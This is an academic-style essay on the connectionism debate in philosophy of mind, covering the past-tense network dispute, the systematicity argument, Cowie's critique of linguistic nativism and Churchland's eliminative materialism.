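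Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds so that the network could take in words of different lengths. *Came*, for example, becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. With 35 sounds, there are 35³, or 42,875, possible triples even before counting word boundaries, and connecting every input triple to every output triple would take nearly two billion connections. They therefore described the triples by broader features, such as "a consonant that interrupts the airflow, then a vowel, then another such consonant". This left 460 input units for the verb's stem and 460 output units for its past tense. Every input unit was connected directly to every output unit, with no hidden units, which makes 211,600 weights. When an output unit stayed off but should have come on, training raised the weights from all active inputs by a fixed step, and it lowered them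 after the opposite mistake.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, presenting each verb ten times. They then added 410 more, mostly regular, and trained it on all 420 for another 190 rounds. Its performance on the common irregular verbs went through the same three stages as children's. The network did well on them at first, then favoured forms like *comed* for about twenty rounds, and gradually recovered.

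A much smaller network in the same chapter shows the cause more clearly. It has eight input and eight output units, and each input pattern switches on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The rule is to repeat the first two and swap 7 with 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible patterns is 1-4-7, which stays the same. After training on the exception and one regular pattern, the network gets about 90% of output units right on both. After ten rounds on all 18 patterns, it gets the exception badly wrong, because the 17 regular patterns push the shared weights the other way. Once errors on the regular patterns become rare, the exception has more influence on the weights, and after 500 rounds the network handles it too, without ever adopting a rule or adding an exception to a list.

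Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the main network on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, 72 regular and 14 irregular. The network could give several answers of different strengths for each verb, and they counted every answer above a threshold. For 48 of the regular verbs, the correct form was the only answer. For another 12, it appeared alongside a wrong one, as when *mail* produced both *mailed* and *membled*. Six regular verbs produced only wrong answers, and six, including *jump* and *soak*, produced none. For the irregular verbs, the network produced *wept* and *clung*, but also *weeped* and *clinged*. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules".

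Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), counted 24 failures out of 72 on the same test, because they did not accept a correct answer that came with a wrong one. Their score is fairer for a model of adult speech, since no adult hesitates between *kid* and *kidded*. They traced many of the failures to the network's lack of a variable. The rule "add *-d* to the stem" applies to any stem, whatever it sounds like. The network only associates particular sound features with each other, so a new verb with the wrong features can leave it with no answer.

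They also objected to the coding. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes *albal*, "straight", from *albalbal*, "ramrod straight", but the two words contain the same triples, so the network could not distinguish them. It could learn to reverse a word, turning *pit* into *tip*, as easily as it could learn to copy one, although no human language forms words that way. A network that receives only sounds must also give *write* and *right* the same past tense, whereas English has *wrote* and *righted*. And the middle stage, in which the network produced forms like *comed*, depended heavily on the training schedule, in which the share of irregular verbs fell suddenly from 80% to 20%. Rumelhart and McClelland defended the schedule by pointing to the rapid growth of children's vocabularies. But a survey that Pinker and Prince cited found that the proportion of irregular verbs children hear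 stays about the same.

Most of these objections concern one early network. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads the sounds of a verb in order and writes out the past tense one sound at a time, which avoids the problem with triples. It got 98.9% of unseen regular verbs right and 28.6% of unseen irregular ones. The low score on irregular verbs is not a serious failing, since nobody could guess *went* from *go*, and the network's mistakes on them were all errors like *throwed*, which children also make. These results don't show whether the network contains something equivalent to Pinker and Prince's variable. Kirov and Cotterell called its internal computations opaque and didn't try to say whether it processes regular and irregular verbs along separate paths.

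A network that agrees with people on real verbs may not agree with them on invented ones. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 copies of this kind of network from different random starting weights. All of them learned the training verbs almost perfectly. The researchers then compared the networks' past tenses for made-up verbs such as *scride* with those people had supplied. For regular forms, the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across runs. Even when the researchers pooled 50 networks as if they were 50 people, the fit was worse than that of an older model with explicit, weighted rules. However, when Kirov and Cotterell ran that older model, it never preferred the irregular form of any verb, including those it had trained on.

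Newer designs still don't generalize as people do. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared models with people using made-up Spanish verbs from an earlier experiment with 107 native speakers. Looking back on the past-tense debate after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut thought it was unclear who had won, although language researchers had adopted the network's core ideas.

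Fodor's theory depends only partly on the answer. A symbol system can have rules built into it without storing them as text, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that classical models (their name for symbol systems) need not contain explicit rules. A network that formed past tenses perfectly would undermine the inference from rule-like behaviour to a stored rule, but it would barely affect the second claim, that representations have parts and a syntax.

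### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore argued from the structure of thoughts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that the jay chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the jay.
2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind's architecture has to explain it.
3. If thoughts have parts and a syntax, the explanation is easy, because both thoughts use the same parts and the same way of combining them.
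4. A network whose representations lack such parts does not explain it, because the network could have one thought without the other.
5. A network whose representations do have such parts, and whose processes respond to them, is a symbol system made of units.
6. So a network either fails to explain systematic thought or merely implements a symbol system.

*Systematicity redux* spells out the resulting dilemma for connectionism. A network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of cognition, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

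The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from language. Someone who has memorised a phrase book may understand one sentence and not its variant with the nouns swapped, but a fluent speaker understands both. Fodor held that understanding a sentence means having the thought it expresses, so if understanding is systematic, thought is too. A related argument starts from productivity, the ability to form endless new thoughts, for example by joining any two with "and". Arguing from systematicity is safer because it doesn't assume that anyone can have infinitely many thoughts.

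A network that infers A from A&B illustrates premise 4. One node is labeled "A&B", another is labeled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node doesn't. If we relabel the nodes, the network runs exactly as before, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the tape machine does. Likewise, a network could have a node for *the jay chased the cat* without having one for *the cat chased the jay*. Even if each node were spread over a thousand units, those units would not need to stand for parts of the thought.

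Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that this describes the wrong networks. Researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. If so, premise 5 applies, and a network with structured representations may just be a symbol system.

Other critics objected to the early premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Matthews challenged premise 1, arguing that a variant permitted by the rules of syntax need not be thinkable. Kenneth Aizawa challenged premise 3, arguing that many symbol systems are not systematic either. Aizawa's objection seems right, since a programmer could easily write a grammar that allows *jay* only before the verb and *cat* only after it. Parts and syntax make systematicity possible, but explaining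 it also requires rules that treat all nouns alike, and a symbol system need not have such rules.

### Binding a role to a filler

Paul Smolensky's answer to the dilemma, the tensor-product representation, gives a network structured representations that do not contain their parts in the way an expression on a tape does. Each thought consists of roles, such as *chaser* and *chased*, and fillers, such as *jay* and *cat*, and each role or filler is a list of numbers. The network binds a filler to a role by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and it combines bindings by adding the results.

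Let *jay* be (2, 1) and *cat* be (1, 3), and let *chaser* be (0.6, 0.8) and *chased* be (0.8, −0.6). Then *the jay chased the cat* is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\\2.4&-1.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

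The network stores the thought as the activations of four units: 2, 1, 3 and −1. Both animals contribute to each number, but the network can still recover who did the chasing. It multiplies each row by the role *chaser* and adds the products: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1. The result, (2, 1), is the jay. Doing the same with *chased* gives (1, 3), the cat. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length 1.

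The network can also process the whole thought without taking it apart. Replace each row (x, y) with

$$(0.96x+0.28y,\;\; 0.28x-0.96y)$$

and the four activations become 2.2, −0.4, 2.6 and 1.8, which is exactly the pattern for *the cat chased the jay*. Each new activation is a weighted sum of old ones, so a single layer of connections can do this, and the same weights work for any two fillers.

This directly challenges premise 5. The representation has a structure of roles and fillers, and the process responds to that structure, but the token of *the jay chased the cat* contains no token of *jay*. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a symbol system's complex expressions to literally contain their parts.

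Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the missing tokens are the problem. They argued that only the activations 2, 1, 3 and −1 exist and have effects. The vector for *jay* is just something a mathematician can compute from them, so it can't be among the causes of what the network does. This conclusion seems premature, because a unit that receives the top row through weights of 0.6 and 0.8 computes the jay's first number and can pass it on.

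Smolensky designed his scheme, but networks can also learn to do something similar. Jordan Pollack trained networks to compress a sentence into a single pattern of activations, and used these patterns to turn "Mary loved John" into "John loved Mary". David Chalmers extended the method to turning active sentences into passive ones, including sentences the network had not met. These results count against premise 4, as long as the compressed patterns have no parts in Fodor's sense. Fodor and McLaughlin answered that one can force a network to be systematic, but that symbol systems are naturally systematic, because the rules that allow one expression automatically allow its variant. In effect they were insisting on premise 2, that a theory has to explain why minds are bound to be systematic, not just show that a network can be. Aizawa's objection applies here too, since the grammar that restricts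 *jay* to one position belongs to a symbol system. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists the networks of Smolensky, Pollack and Chalmers among the attempted answers and finds it generally unclear whether they meet the challenge.

### Are symbols still needed?

In 2022 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum renewed the case for a language of thought in *The Best Game in Town*, relying more on experiments than on systematicity. They list six properties that tend to occur together in language-like representations: discrete parts, roles that are independent of their fillers, predicates that take arguments, logical operators, availability for inference, and abstract content. They find evidence of this cluster in adult perception and in infants and animals without a public language. If they are right, Fodor's second claim holds for much of thought, whether or not premises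 1 and 2 are true. But their evidence doesn't settle premise 5. Smolensky's vectors already have one of the six properties, roles that are independent of their fillers, since *jay* is (2, 1) in every role.

Research on trained networks bears more directly on premise 4. Researchers usually withhold certain combinations during training, then test the network on them. Millière and Buckner distinguish two kinds of test. In lexical generalisation, a known word appears in a familiar structure in which it never occurred during training. For example, a noun that occurred only as a subject now appears as an object. Standard transformers are nearly perfect at this, so a network without built-in symbols can handle the example of the jay and the cat. In structural generalisation, the structure itself is new, such as a chain of phrases like *the key in the box on the table* that is longer than any in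 training. Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found in 2022 that standard transformers failed almost completely at this.

That failure would support premise 4 if it were a failure to combine parts. Millière and Buckner describe later work that attributed part of the failure to the benchmark. Its notation for meanings contained accidental regularities, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, and transformers learned these. When researchers changed the training data to remove the regularities without changing the meanings, the scores improved significantly.

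Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on a long series of small invented languages, each with rules it had to infer from a few examples. On new instructions it matched human accuracy and reproduced characteristic human mistakes. The mistakes matter for premise 1, because if people are only roughly systematic, a theory on which they must be perfectly systematic predicts more systematicity than they have. According to Millière and Buckner, critics found that the network failed when a task required more repetitions than it had met in training, and that its success depended on which label went with which meaning. A symbol system with a rule for repeating an action three times can usually repeat it thirty times. How damaging the network's failures are depends on whether one wants a model of an ideal reasoner or of people. Fodor and McLaughlin could add that such training clearly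 forces the network to be systematic. But children also learn in a structured environment, and it's not obvious why an explanation of systematicity should leave the environment out.

The most recent research examines the networks' internal mechanisms, which bears on premise 5. Millière and Buckner report that transformers trained on artificial data in 2025 learned to bind variables to values, with specialised circuits that use the activations as addressable memory. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a mechanism in existing language models that adds a "binding" vector to an entity and its attribute to mark that they belong together. This is simpler than Smolensky's multiplication but serves the same purpose. Later networks may therefore be able to learn the variable that Pinker and Prince found missing from the 1986 network.

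A defender of Fodor can take these circuits as confirmation that systematic networks implement symbol systems. Pinker and Prince supply a useful standard for that claim. A program describes exactly, at its own level, what a computer does. If transformers implement a symbol system in this sense, the description in terms of variables and values should hold wherever the circuit operates, including on inputs longer or more deeply nested than those in training. If the binding gradually breaks down outside the range of the training data, the symbolic description is only a good approximation, which is roughly how Rumelhart and McClelland viewed rules.

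## Cowie on whether speakers implicitly know a grammar

A transformer can learn from data to bind variables to values. Chomsky argued that children could not learn a grammar from data alone, so they must be born knowing part of it. If he is right, every speaker has at least some tacit knowledge of grammar. Fiona Cowie's *What's Within?* (1999) attacks this argument. Cowie does not object to mental representation, but she doubts that a correct grammar of English describes what English speakers represent.

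### Five theses

Cowie divides Chomsky's position into five theses, which Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, quote in full. In brief:

1. Representationalism: explaining how people acquire and master a language requires mental states with content, and processes that manipulate them.
2. Biological boundedness: the inborn structure of the mind limits which thoughts people can think.
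3. Domain specificity: people can learn a language only if principles specific to language constrain their thoughts about it.
4. Innateness: the constraints on learners' thoughts are innate.
5. Universal grammar: the principles in the third thesis are those of Universal Grammar, Chomsky's theory of what all human languages have in common.

Behaviourists reject all five, and Chomsky accepts all five. Cowie places three positions in between, which differ over the last three theses.

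| Position | Domain specificity | Innateness | Universal grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnamian empiricism | no | yes | no |
| Enlightened empiricism | yes | no | no |
| Weak nativism | yes | yes | no |
| Chomskyan nativism | yes | yes | yes |

Putnamian empiricism is named after Hilary Putnam, who thought that general intelligence was enough for learning a language. Enlightened empiricists agree with Chomsky that a child needs guidance specific to language, but think it comes from what she learned earlier. The blog post *Rebuttal and Surrebuttal* (2018) gives the example of a three-year-old whose preconceptions come from what she learned at two.

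Cowie accepts the first thesis. Boucher and Gold (2002), in *A computational approach to linguistic knowledge*, quote her verdict that Chomsky's defeat of behaviourism was "decisive" because it established representationalism. She explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* (2008). The behaviourist B. F. Skinner took knowing English to be a set of dispositions, such as the disposition to say "Please close the door!" when there is a cold draught. But people can say almost anything in a draught, and what they say depends on their beliefs, desires and knowledge of their language. Cowie is therefore not an eliminativist about representations or beliefs.

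### Turning statements into questions

The standard example in this dispute is the English yes-no question. *The key is old* becomes *Is the key old?* A child who heard only short sentences like these could arrive at either of two rules:

- The first-auxiliary rule: move the first *is* to the front.
- The main-clause rule: move the *is* of the main clause to the front.

The two rules produce different questions when the subject contains its own *is*. From *The key that is in the cabinet is old*, the main-clause rule produces *Is the key that is in the cabinet old?* The first-auxiliary rule produces *Is the key that in the cabinet is old?*, which no English speaker accepts.

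The argument from the poverty of the stimulus generalises from such cases. In Laurence and Margolis's version it runs roughly as follows:

1. Indefinitely many sets of principles fit the regularities in what children hear.
2. The correct set is usually no simpler or more natural than the others.
3. The data that would decide between them are often not available to a child who is an empiricist learner, one with no innate knowledge or biases specific to language.
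4. So an empiricist learner could not reliably arrive at the correct grammar.
5. Children do reliably arrive at it.
6. So children are not empiricist learners.

The conclusion only rules out one kind of learner. It leaves open what the innate contribution is, and in particular whether it is knowledge.

In an experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, thirty children aged three to five had to ask a puppet questions with more than one auxiliary. None of them made the first-auxiliary mistake. Cowie pointed out that they might have heard the sentences that decide between the rules before they turned three. Cowie's *Notes to Innateness and Language*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Geoffrey Sampson's estimate that even a "linguistically deprived" three-year-old hears one about every other day. It also reports Michael Tomasello's finding that a child may use the formula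 *Is it* plus an adjective correctly and still say *Are the clouds are moving?* Neither rule produces that question, so such a child seems to be learning questions formula by formula.

Laurence and Margolis think Cowie makes the problem look too easy by considering only two rules. A child might suppose, for example, that a speaker may move either *is*. Every correct question fits this third rule, so no correct question can refute it, and parents rarely tell children which sentences are wrong.

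But a learner that keeps track of probabilities can reject the either-auxiliary rule without correction. Suppose it starts by giving the first-auxiliary rule a probability of 0.6, the either-auxiliary rule 0.3 and the main-clause rule 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies each by the probability of what it hears if that rule is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Short questions change nothing, because all three rules predict them equally well. One question like *Is the key that is in the cabinet old?* eliminates the first-auxiliary rule. If speakers could move either *is*, and did so equally often, the question would have this form only half the time. That leaves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the either-auxiliary rule and 0.1 for the main-clause rule, or 60% and 40% after rescaling. After ten such questions, the main-clause rule has a probability of 99.7%. At Sampson's rate, hearing ten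 would take about three weeks.

In her 1997 paper *The Logical Problem of Language Acquisition*, Cowie made the general point that the sentences people do say can count against a hypothesis that predicts others they never say. She also thought that the argument, as nativists used it, would prove too much, because people learn what a curry is mostly from examples, and nobody infers that they have an innate faculty for learning this.

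Laurence and Margolis would reply that a real child has far more than three hypotheses to consider. English has 23 auxiliaries, which can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10²² ways, and only 99 combinations are grammatical. But if every sentence eliminated half the remaining possibilities, 75 sentences would be enough to reduce 2.6 × 10²² to one. The main difficulty is that statistics can select a hypothesis only after something has supplied it, and the learner in the calculation already had the main-clause rule on its list, stated in terms of main clauses.

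### From contentful states to a known grammar

Chomsky's supporters say that what supplies them is innate knowledge of Universal Grammar. Getting there from representationalism takes several steps, which one can reconstruct like this:

1. Speakers' mastery of English depends on mental states with content.
2. Some of that content concerns the structure of English sentences.
3. Grammar G is the best account of that structure.
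4. So speakers implicitly know G.
5. G conforms to Universal Grammar, which no child could have learned from the sentences around her.
6. So children innately know Universal Grammar.

Cowie accepts the first step. In her encyclopedia entry she assumes the second, though she points out that Devitt denies it. She resists the move from the third to the fourth. In her dissertation, *Innate Ideas* (1994), she concluded that grammars are "psychologically real" in such a weak sense that people's mastery of language gives nativists little support.

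According to Laurence and Margolis, Cowie's argument for this is that Chomsky gets from the third step to the fourth by stipulation. He treats linguistics as a branch of psychology, so whatever belongs to the grammar automatically belongs to the speaker's competence. Cowie prefers Devitt and Kim Sterelny's view that linguists study languages in abstraction from the people who speak them, much as one could study the presidential veto without studying the psychology of presidents. On this view, which fits Devitt's account of competence as a skill, the fourth step doesn't follow from the third.

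For example, one of Tomasello's children who relies on the formula *Is it* plus an adjective has a state with content about English questions. As long as she uses the formula correctly, her questions also fit the main-clause rule. But it would be wrong to say that she knows the rule, since what she knows is a formula that happens to agree with it over a limited range.

Laurence and Margolis reply that Chomsky's theory of the child's innate endowment is an empirical hypothesis, as open to refutation as a biologist's theory of the structure of DNA. This seems right, and it answers the charge of stipulation. But the hypothesis that speakers know G still needs evidence of the kind Evans described.

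A defender of Chomsky could also say that the fourth step claims less than it seems to. According to *Chomsky cognizing and tacit knowledge*, he always used "knowledge" only as a label for what linguists want to explain, without presupposing what kind of states explain it. On this reading, the fourth step is safe because it adds very little to the third. But this reading undermines the last step, because innate knowledge of Universal Grammar was supposed to explain how children learn a language, and a label for the facts to be explained can't do that.

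Cowie's view of what is innate seems to have changed. According to Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Review of What's Within*, Cowie's book tentatively endorses weak nativism because of evidence from language disorders and from children who create new languages out of pidgins. In a later magazine article, *What Do Babies Know About Language?*, Cowie calls herself a non-nativist. She allows for innate knowledge and capacities that help children learn a language, provided that none of them are specific to language. As an example, she mentions experiments by Jenny Saffran in which eight-month-old babies heard two minutes of artificial speech and could then pick out its "words" from the probabilities with which sounds followed one another. These babies have a useful way of processing sounds, but it would be strange to call it an opinion about language.

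### The nativists' replies

The book provoked much argument. Cowie compared arguing with some nativists to arguing with a cricket bat, but exempted Louise Antony and Robert Matthews, whose criticisms she answered in *On Cussing in Church* (2001). *Rebuttal and Surrebuttal* reports Fodor's reply that Cowie demanded an exact doctrine from nativists without ever saying what she meant by learning. He thought that in the historical debate "innate" had meant little more than "not learned", and "learned" little more than "not innate". Cowie conceded that she had not discussed enlightened empiricism adequately and would do it differently if she could write the book again.

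Her critics objected most strongly to that position, asking how children could have learned the language-specific guidance they need. Cowie herself considered this "iterated" argument and admitted its appeal. It is hard to see how a child could learn the rules of English from English sentences, and much harder to see how a child could learn the principles common to all languages from the sentences of one. Cowie answered that the guidance need not be Universal Grammar. Laurence and Margolis think this misses the point, because whatever guides the child through so many possible rules must be rich and intricate, and so just as hard to learn.

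They have a good case against any empiricist who can't say what the earlier guidance is or where it came from. But the iterated argument is about where the guidance comes from, so it would apply equally to a child who was guided by a well-designed mechanism and knew no principles.

John Collins objected that Cowie misreads the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument as a direct claim about the data. In his view, the argument starts from the contrast between the child's general initial state and the specific, complicated final state. If so, finding a few complex questions in a corpus does little to weaken it. But this version depends even more on the fourth step, because it needs an account of the final state. If that state is a body of formulas and habits that only partly matches the grammar, there is less for the initial state to explain.

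Crain and Pietroski, in *Nature, Nurture and Universal Grammar*, give better evidence that the final state is rich. Someone who asks *Was the child who lost kept away from the other children?* is asking whether someone kept the losing child away. The sentence can't be used to ask whether a child who was lost kept away, though that would be a sensible question. Nobody teaches children which meanings a sentence lacks. Crain and Pietroski also argue that children depart from the language around them only in ways that other human languages allow. An English-speaking child might, for example, temporarily use a construction found in German or a Romance language. If this is generally true, it is hard to explain by formulas picked up from English, and it suggests that something in the child restricts the options.

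### Constraints that nobody represents

Boucher and Gold argue that this something need not be a representation of the restrictions. Their model is the computational theory of vision associated with David Marr. Imagine two successive frames of a film, each showing several dots. To see how the dots have moved, the visual system has to match each dot in the second frame with one in the first, and the frames themselves don't determine which. One solution is to match each dot with its nearest neighbour. This usually gives the right answer because of how solid objects move. (Boucher and Gold think the visual system almost certainly uses something more complicated.)

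A system that worked this way would behave as if it assumed that objects move short distances between frames, but it need not contain that assumption. Evolution could have favoured the mechanism because objects do move like that. The principle would then be true of the environment and stated only in the scientist's theory.

Boucher and Gold propose the same for language. A child's language mechanism has to find the right structure for what she hears among a great many candidates. It succeeds because it conforms to certain constraints, which no part of it represents. They replace representationalism with this claim and argue that it fits well with domain specificity, innateness and biological boundedness. One could therefore keep Chomskyan linguistics while denying that speakers know its rules.

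Cowie's first thesis requires only mental states with content, but Boucher and Gold take it to require states that represent the rules of language. The mechanism they propose forms representations of utterances without representing the principles by which it forms them. Cummins's chess program similarly represented the board but merely executed its instructions. Boucher and Gold's argument therefore supports Cowie's doubt about the fourth step without threatening the first.

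But the comparison with vision has a weakness. Objects would move in the same way if no animal could see, whereas English questions have their form only because of what English speakers do. The "environment" the constraints describe consists of other people with the same mechanism. So Boucher and Gold can't explain a constraint on grammar simply by saying it was true of the world before anyone had the mechanism. They would need to explain how the mechanism and the languages developed together.

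### When is a bias knowledge?

Trained learners raise the same problem and are easier to inspect. Every learner that generalises beyond its data has an inductive bias, and two learners can share a bias for different reasons. William Ramsey and Stephen Stich (1990), in *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism*, distinguished three strengths of nativism. Minimal nativism requires only that the child's learning mechanism favour some grammars over others. Anti-empiricism adds that the mechanism is richer than empiricists can accept, and rationalism adds that it is specific to language. They argued that even successful neural networks would pose little threat to nativism, because a network that learns a grammar has biases too. But a mechanism could meet the conditions for rationalism without containing a statement about grammar.

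David Kirsh (1992), in *PDP Learnability and Innate Knowledge of Language*, pointed out that engineers design networks based on assumptions about what the networks will have to learn. The eight-sentence network, for example, has a single hidden unit, which suits its task because the nouns differ in only one relevant respect. Whoever designed the network had to know that, but it doesn't follow that the network knew anything before training.

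Suppose the Bayesian learner with the same three question rules now starts by giving the main-clause rule a probability of 0.98. It stores a statement of each rule with a number beside it, and an engineer can change the number without changing anything else. If the people around it use the first-auxiliary rule, the number is badly wrong, and the learner will correct it. If any inductive bias deserves to be called innate knowledge, or at least innate opinion, this one does. But the learner is also biased against any fourth rule that isn't on the list. Such a rule can never win, however much evidence supports it, yet the learner stores no statement that it is impossible. The updating procedure is also built in rather than stated, as some operations have to be if the regress of rules is to end.

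We should be careful about concluding that a child is such a learner. The Bayesian model matches some children's choices when its prior is set to 0.98, but those children may not have that number stored anywhere.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, studied how a network's design biases what it learns. They trained networks to form questions from examples that fitted both the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. They also trained networks to change the tense of verbs. Across both tasks, the only design feature that consistently favoured rules based on sentence structure was a tree-shaped arrangement, in which the network combines words phrase by phrase. Such a network treats *the key that is in the cabinet* as one unit, so it is less likely to move the *is* inside it.

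Boucher and Gold's account fits this network well. The network generalises correctly if the language is organised in phrases, but it contains no statement that languages are organised that way. Training changes its weights but not its arrangement, so the network cannot learn otherwise. Its bias therefore seems to be part of its architecture rather than something it knows. The same experiments showed that one can infer little from a bias alone. LSTMs and GRUs, two common types of network that read a sentence word by word, also generalised differently from each other, although neither design has any obvious connection with grammar.

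The results also depend on the training. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How Poor Is the Stimulus?*, trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of adults talking to children. On questions, both types behaved more in line with the first-auxiliary rule than with the structure-based rule. Nativists can fairly take this as evidence that children bring something these networks lack. But Cowie had complained that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument imagines a child locked in a room with recordings of about 18 million sentences. These networks were in much the same situation, with no people or objects to connect the sentences to. How a network generalises may also change with longer training. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that ordinary transformers could come to generalise by sentence structure if training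 continued long after they had learned the training examples.

The hybrid that McCoy and Griffiths describe in *Modeling Rapid Language Learning by Distilling Bayesian Priors into Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) is the hardest to classify. They drew many simple artificial languages from a Bayesian prior and trained a network on one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it would learn the next from few examples. The resulting network learned new artificial languages from limited data, as a Bayesian model can, and could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences.

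If someone used this method to give a network a preference for the main-clause rule, the preference would come from the starting weights rather than the architecture, because the same network with random starting weights would lack it. The network would also have no stored rule with 0.98 beside it. Even if its choices matched the Bayesian learner's exactly, that would show only that both fit the same prior. To find out whether the network represents the preference, one would have to look for a common cause of the kind Davies required and check whether changing it leaves other abilities intact. If the preference were a side effect of thousands of weights that also produce the rest of the network's behaviour, calling it knowledge of a rule would add little to calling it a bias.

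Whether the starting weights contain knowledge can't depend on whether the preference is innate, because the weights are the same either way. If the repeated training stands for evolution, they are the network's innate endowment. If it stands for the child's earlier experience, they are what an enlightened empiricist would expect a child to have learned by the age of three.

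## Churchland: no beliefs, but representations of another kind

A network whose preferences come from its starting weights contains nothing that looks like a sentence. Paul Churchland thinks the same is true of people, and that everyday talk about their beliefs is probably a mistake. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (Churchland, 1981) compares beliefs and desires to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. But Churchland always held that brains have representations, and much of his later work describes the kind he thinks they have instead of beliefs.

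### The argument of 1981

One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are among the things it posits.
2. It explains almost nothing about many central mental phenomena, such as learning, sleep and mental illness.
3. It has hardly improved in 2,500 years.
4. It fits poorly with neuroscience and the rest of natural science.
5. So it is probably false, and beliefs and desires probably don't exist.

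Churchland states his conclusion more cautiously in some places than in others. After laying out the evidence, he says only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, but a few lines later he calls it "quite probably" false.

Nobody remembers learning such a theory, but Churchland thinks people must have one, because they constantly explain and predict each other's behaviour, and that requires laws, if only rough ones. For example, someone who fears that something will happen wants it not to happen. He thinks such laws have the same form as those of physics. The law that a body of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m* uses a relation between numbers, while the law about fear uses a relation between propositions, in this case negation.

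Churchland argues that introspection is a learned habit of applying folk psychology to oneself, rather than direct knowledge of one's beliefs that needs no theory. The idea comes from Wilfrid Sellars, and *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) retells his story about it. In an imaginary tribe that talks only about public objects, a genius named Jones suggests that people who act intelligently in silence are speaking inwardly. The others learn to apply his theory to their neighbours, and then to report their own "thoughts" without first observing their own behaviour. They would talk about thoughts as we do, and just as confidently, even if Jones's theory were false.

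Some philosophers object that folk psychology describes how a rational person ought to think, so people who fall short of it do not refute it. Churchland answers that a law is not a norm just because it involves logical relations, any more than a gas law is a norm because it involves arithmetical ones. He adds that folk psychology also includes generalisations that nobody regards as ideals, such as that people are usually shattered when they learn that their dearest hopes have failed. Other critics point out that people use talk of beliefs to warn, promise and congratulate. Eliminativists can agree, since people can do these things even if folk psychology is false.

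Stich and Ravenscroft raise a more serious difficulty, which is that "folk psychology" has two meanings. It can mean the principles implicit in what people say about minds, or whatever people have in their heads that lets them predict each other. In the second sense, it may not be a set of claims. Perhaps people predict a friend's decision by imagining themselves in the friend's place and seeing what they would decide. A procedure like that can't be false, even if it works badly. The difficulty is especially awkward for Churchland, who came to think that all knowledge consists of connection strengths rather than statements. He can still attack the principles implicit in everyday talk, but people's success in predicting each other may not depend on those principles.

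### Failures, stagnation and isolation

Churchland also lists memory, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, and the ability to catch a ball on the run among the things folk psychology fails to explain. He regards learning as the worst case. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring beliefs, but infants have to learn how to form and store beliefs in the first place, and animals learn without any language.

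Andy Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, endorses the reply that folk psychology was never meant to explain such things. The reply is convincing for sleep and for catching a ball, but less so for learning, because people do explain beliefs by what someone saw or heard. Still, an account of how adults pick up facts could be correct without covering infants. Churchland concedes that the failures don't yet show that folk psychology is false, only that it is superficial.

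Churchland's evidence of stagnation is that we explain each other's behaviour hardly better than Sophocles did. The theory's range has even shrunk, since people once seriously attributed anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. A defender could say that a theory may stay the same because it works. Churchland accepts this for perfect theories, but thinks that one with so many unsolved problems should have made progress on some of them. The strength of this argument depends on the second step, because if the theory was never meant to explain sleep and infant learning, its failure to make progress on them is no sign of decay.

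Churchland thinks the theory does worst on the fourth step, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of human beings that has no place for beliefs. Functionalists reply that beliefs don't need a place in it. They define a belief as whatever state has the right causes and effects, just as a mousetrap is whatever catches mice, so the vocabulary of neuroscience need not include either.

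Churchland answers with an analogy to alchemy. Alchemists explained why metals shine and tend to melt by a spirit they called mercury. Faced with atomic chemistry, a clever alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" names a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with certain other substances. On this reading, many kinds of matter could be in that state, so chemistry could never refute alchemy. Churchland concludes that the functionalist's defence would protect any theory, however bad. He adds that the correct theory of the mind may well be functional, but will resemble folk psychology about as much as chemistry resembles alchemy.

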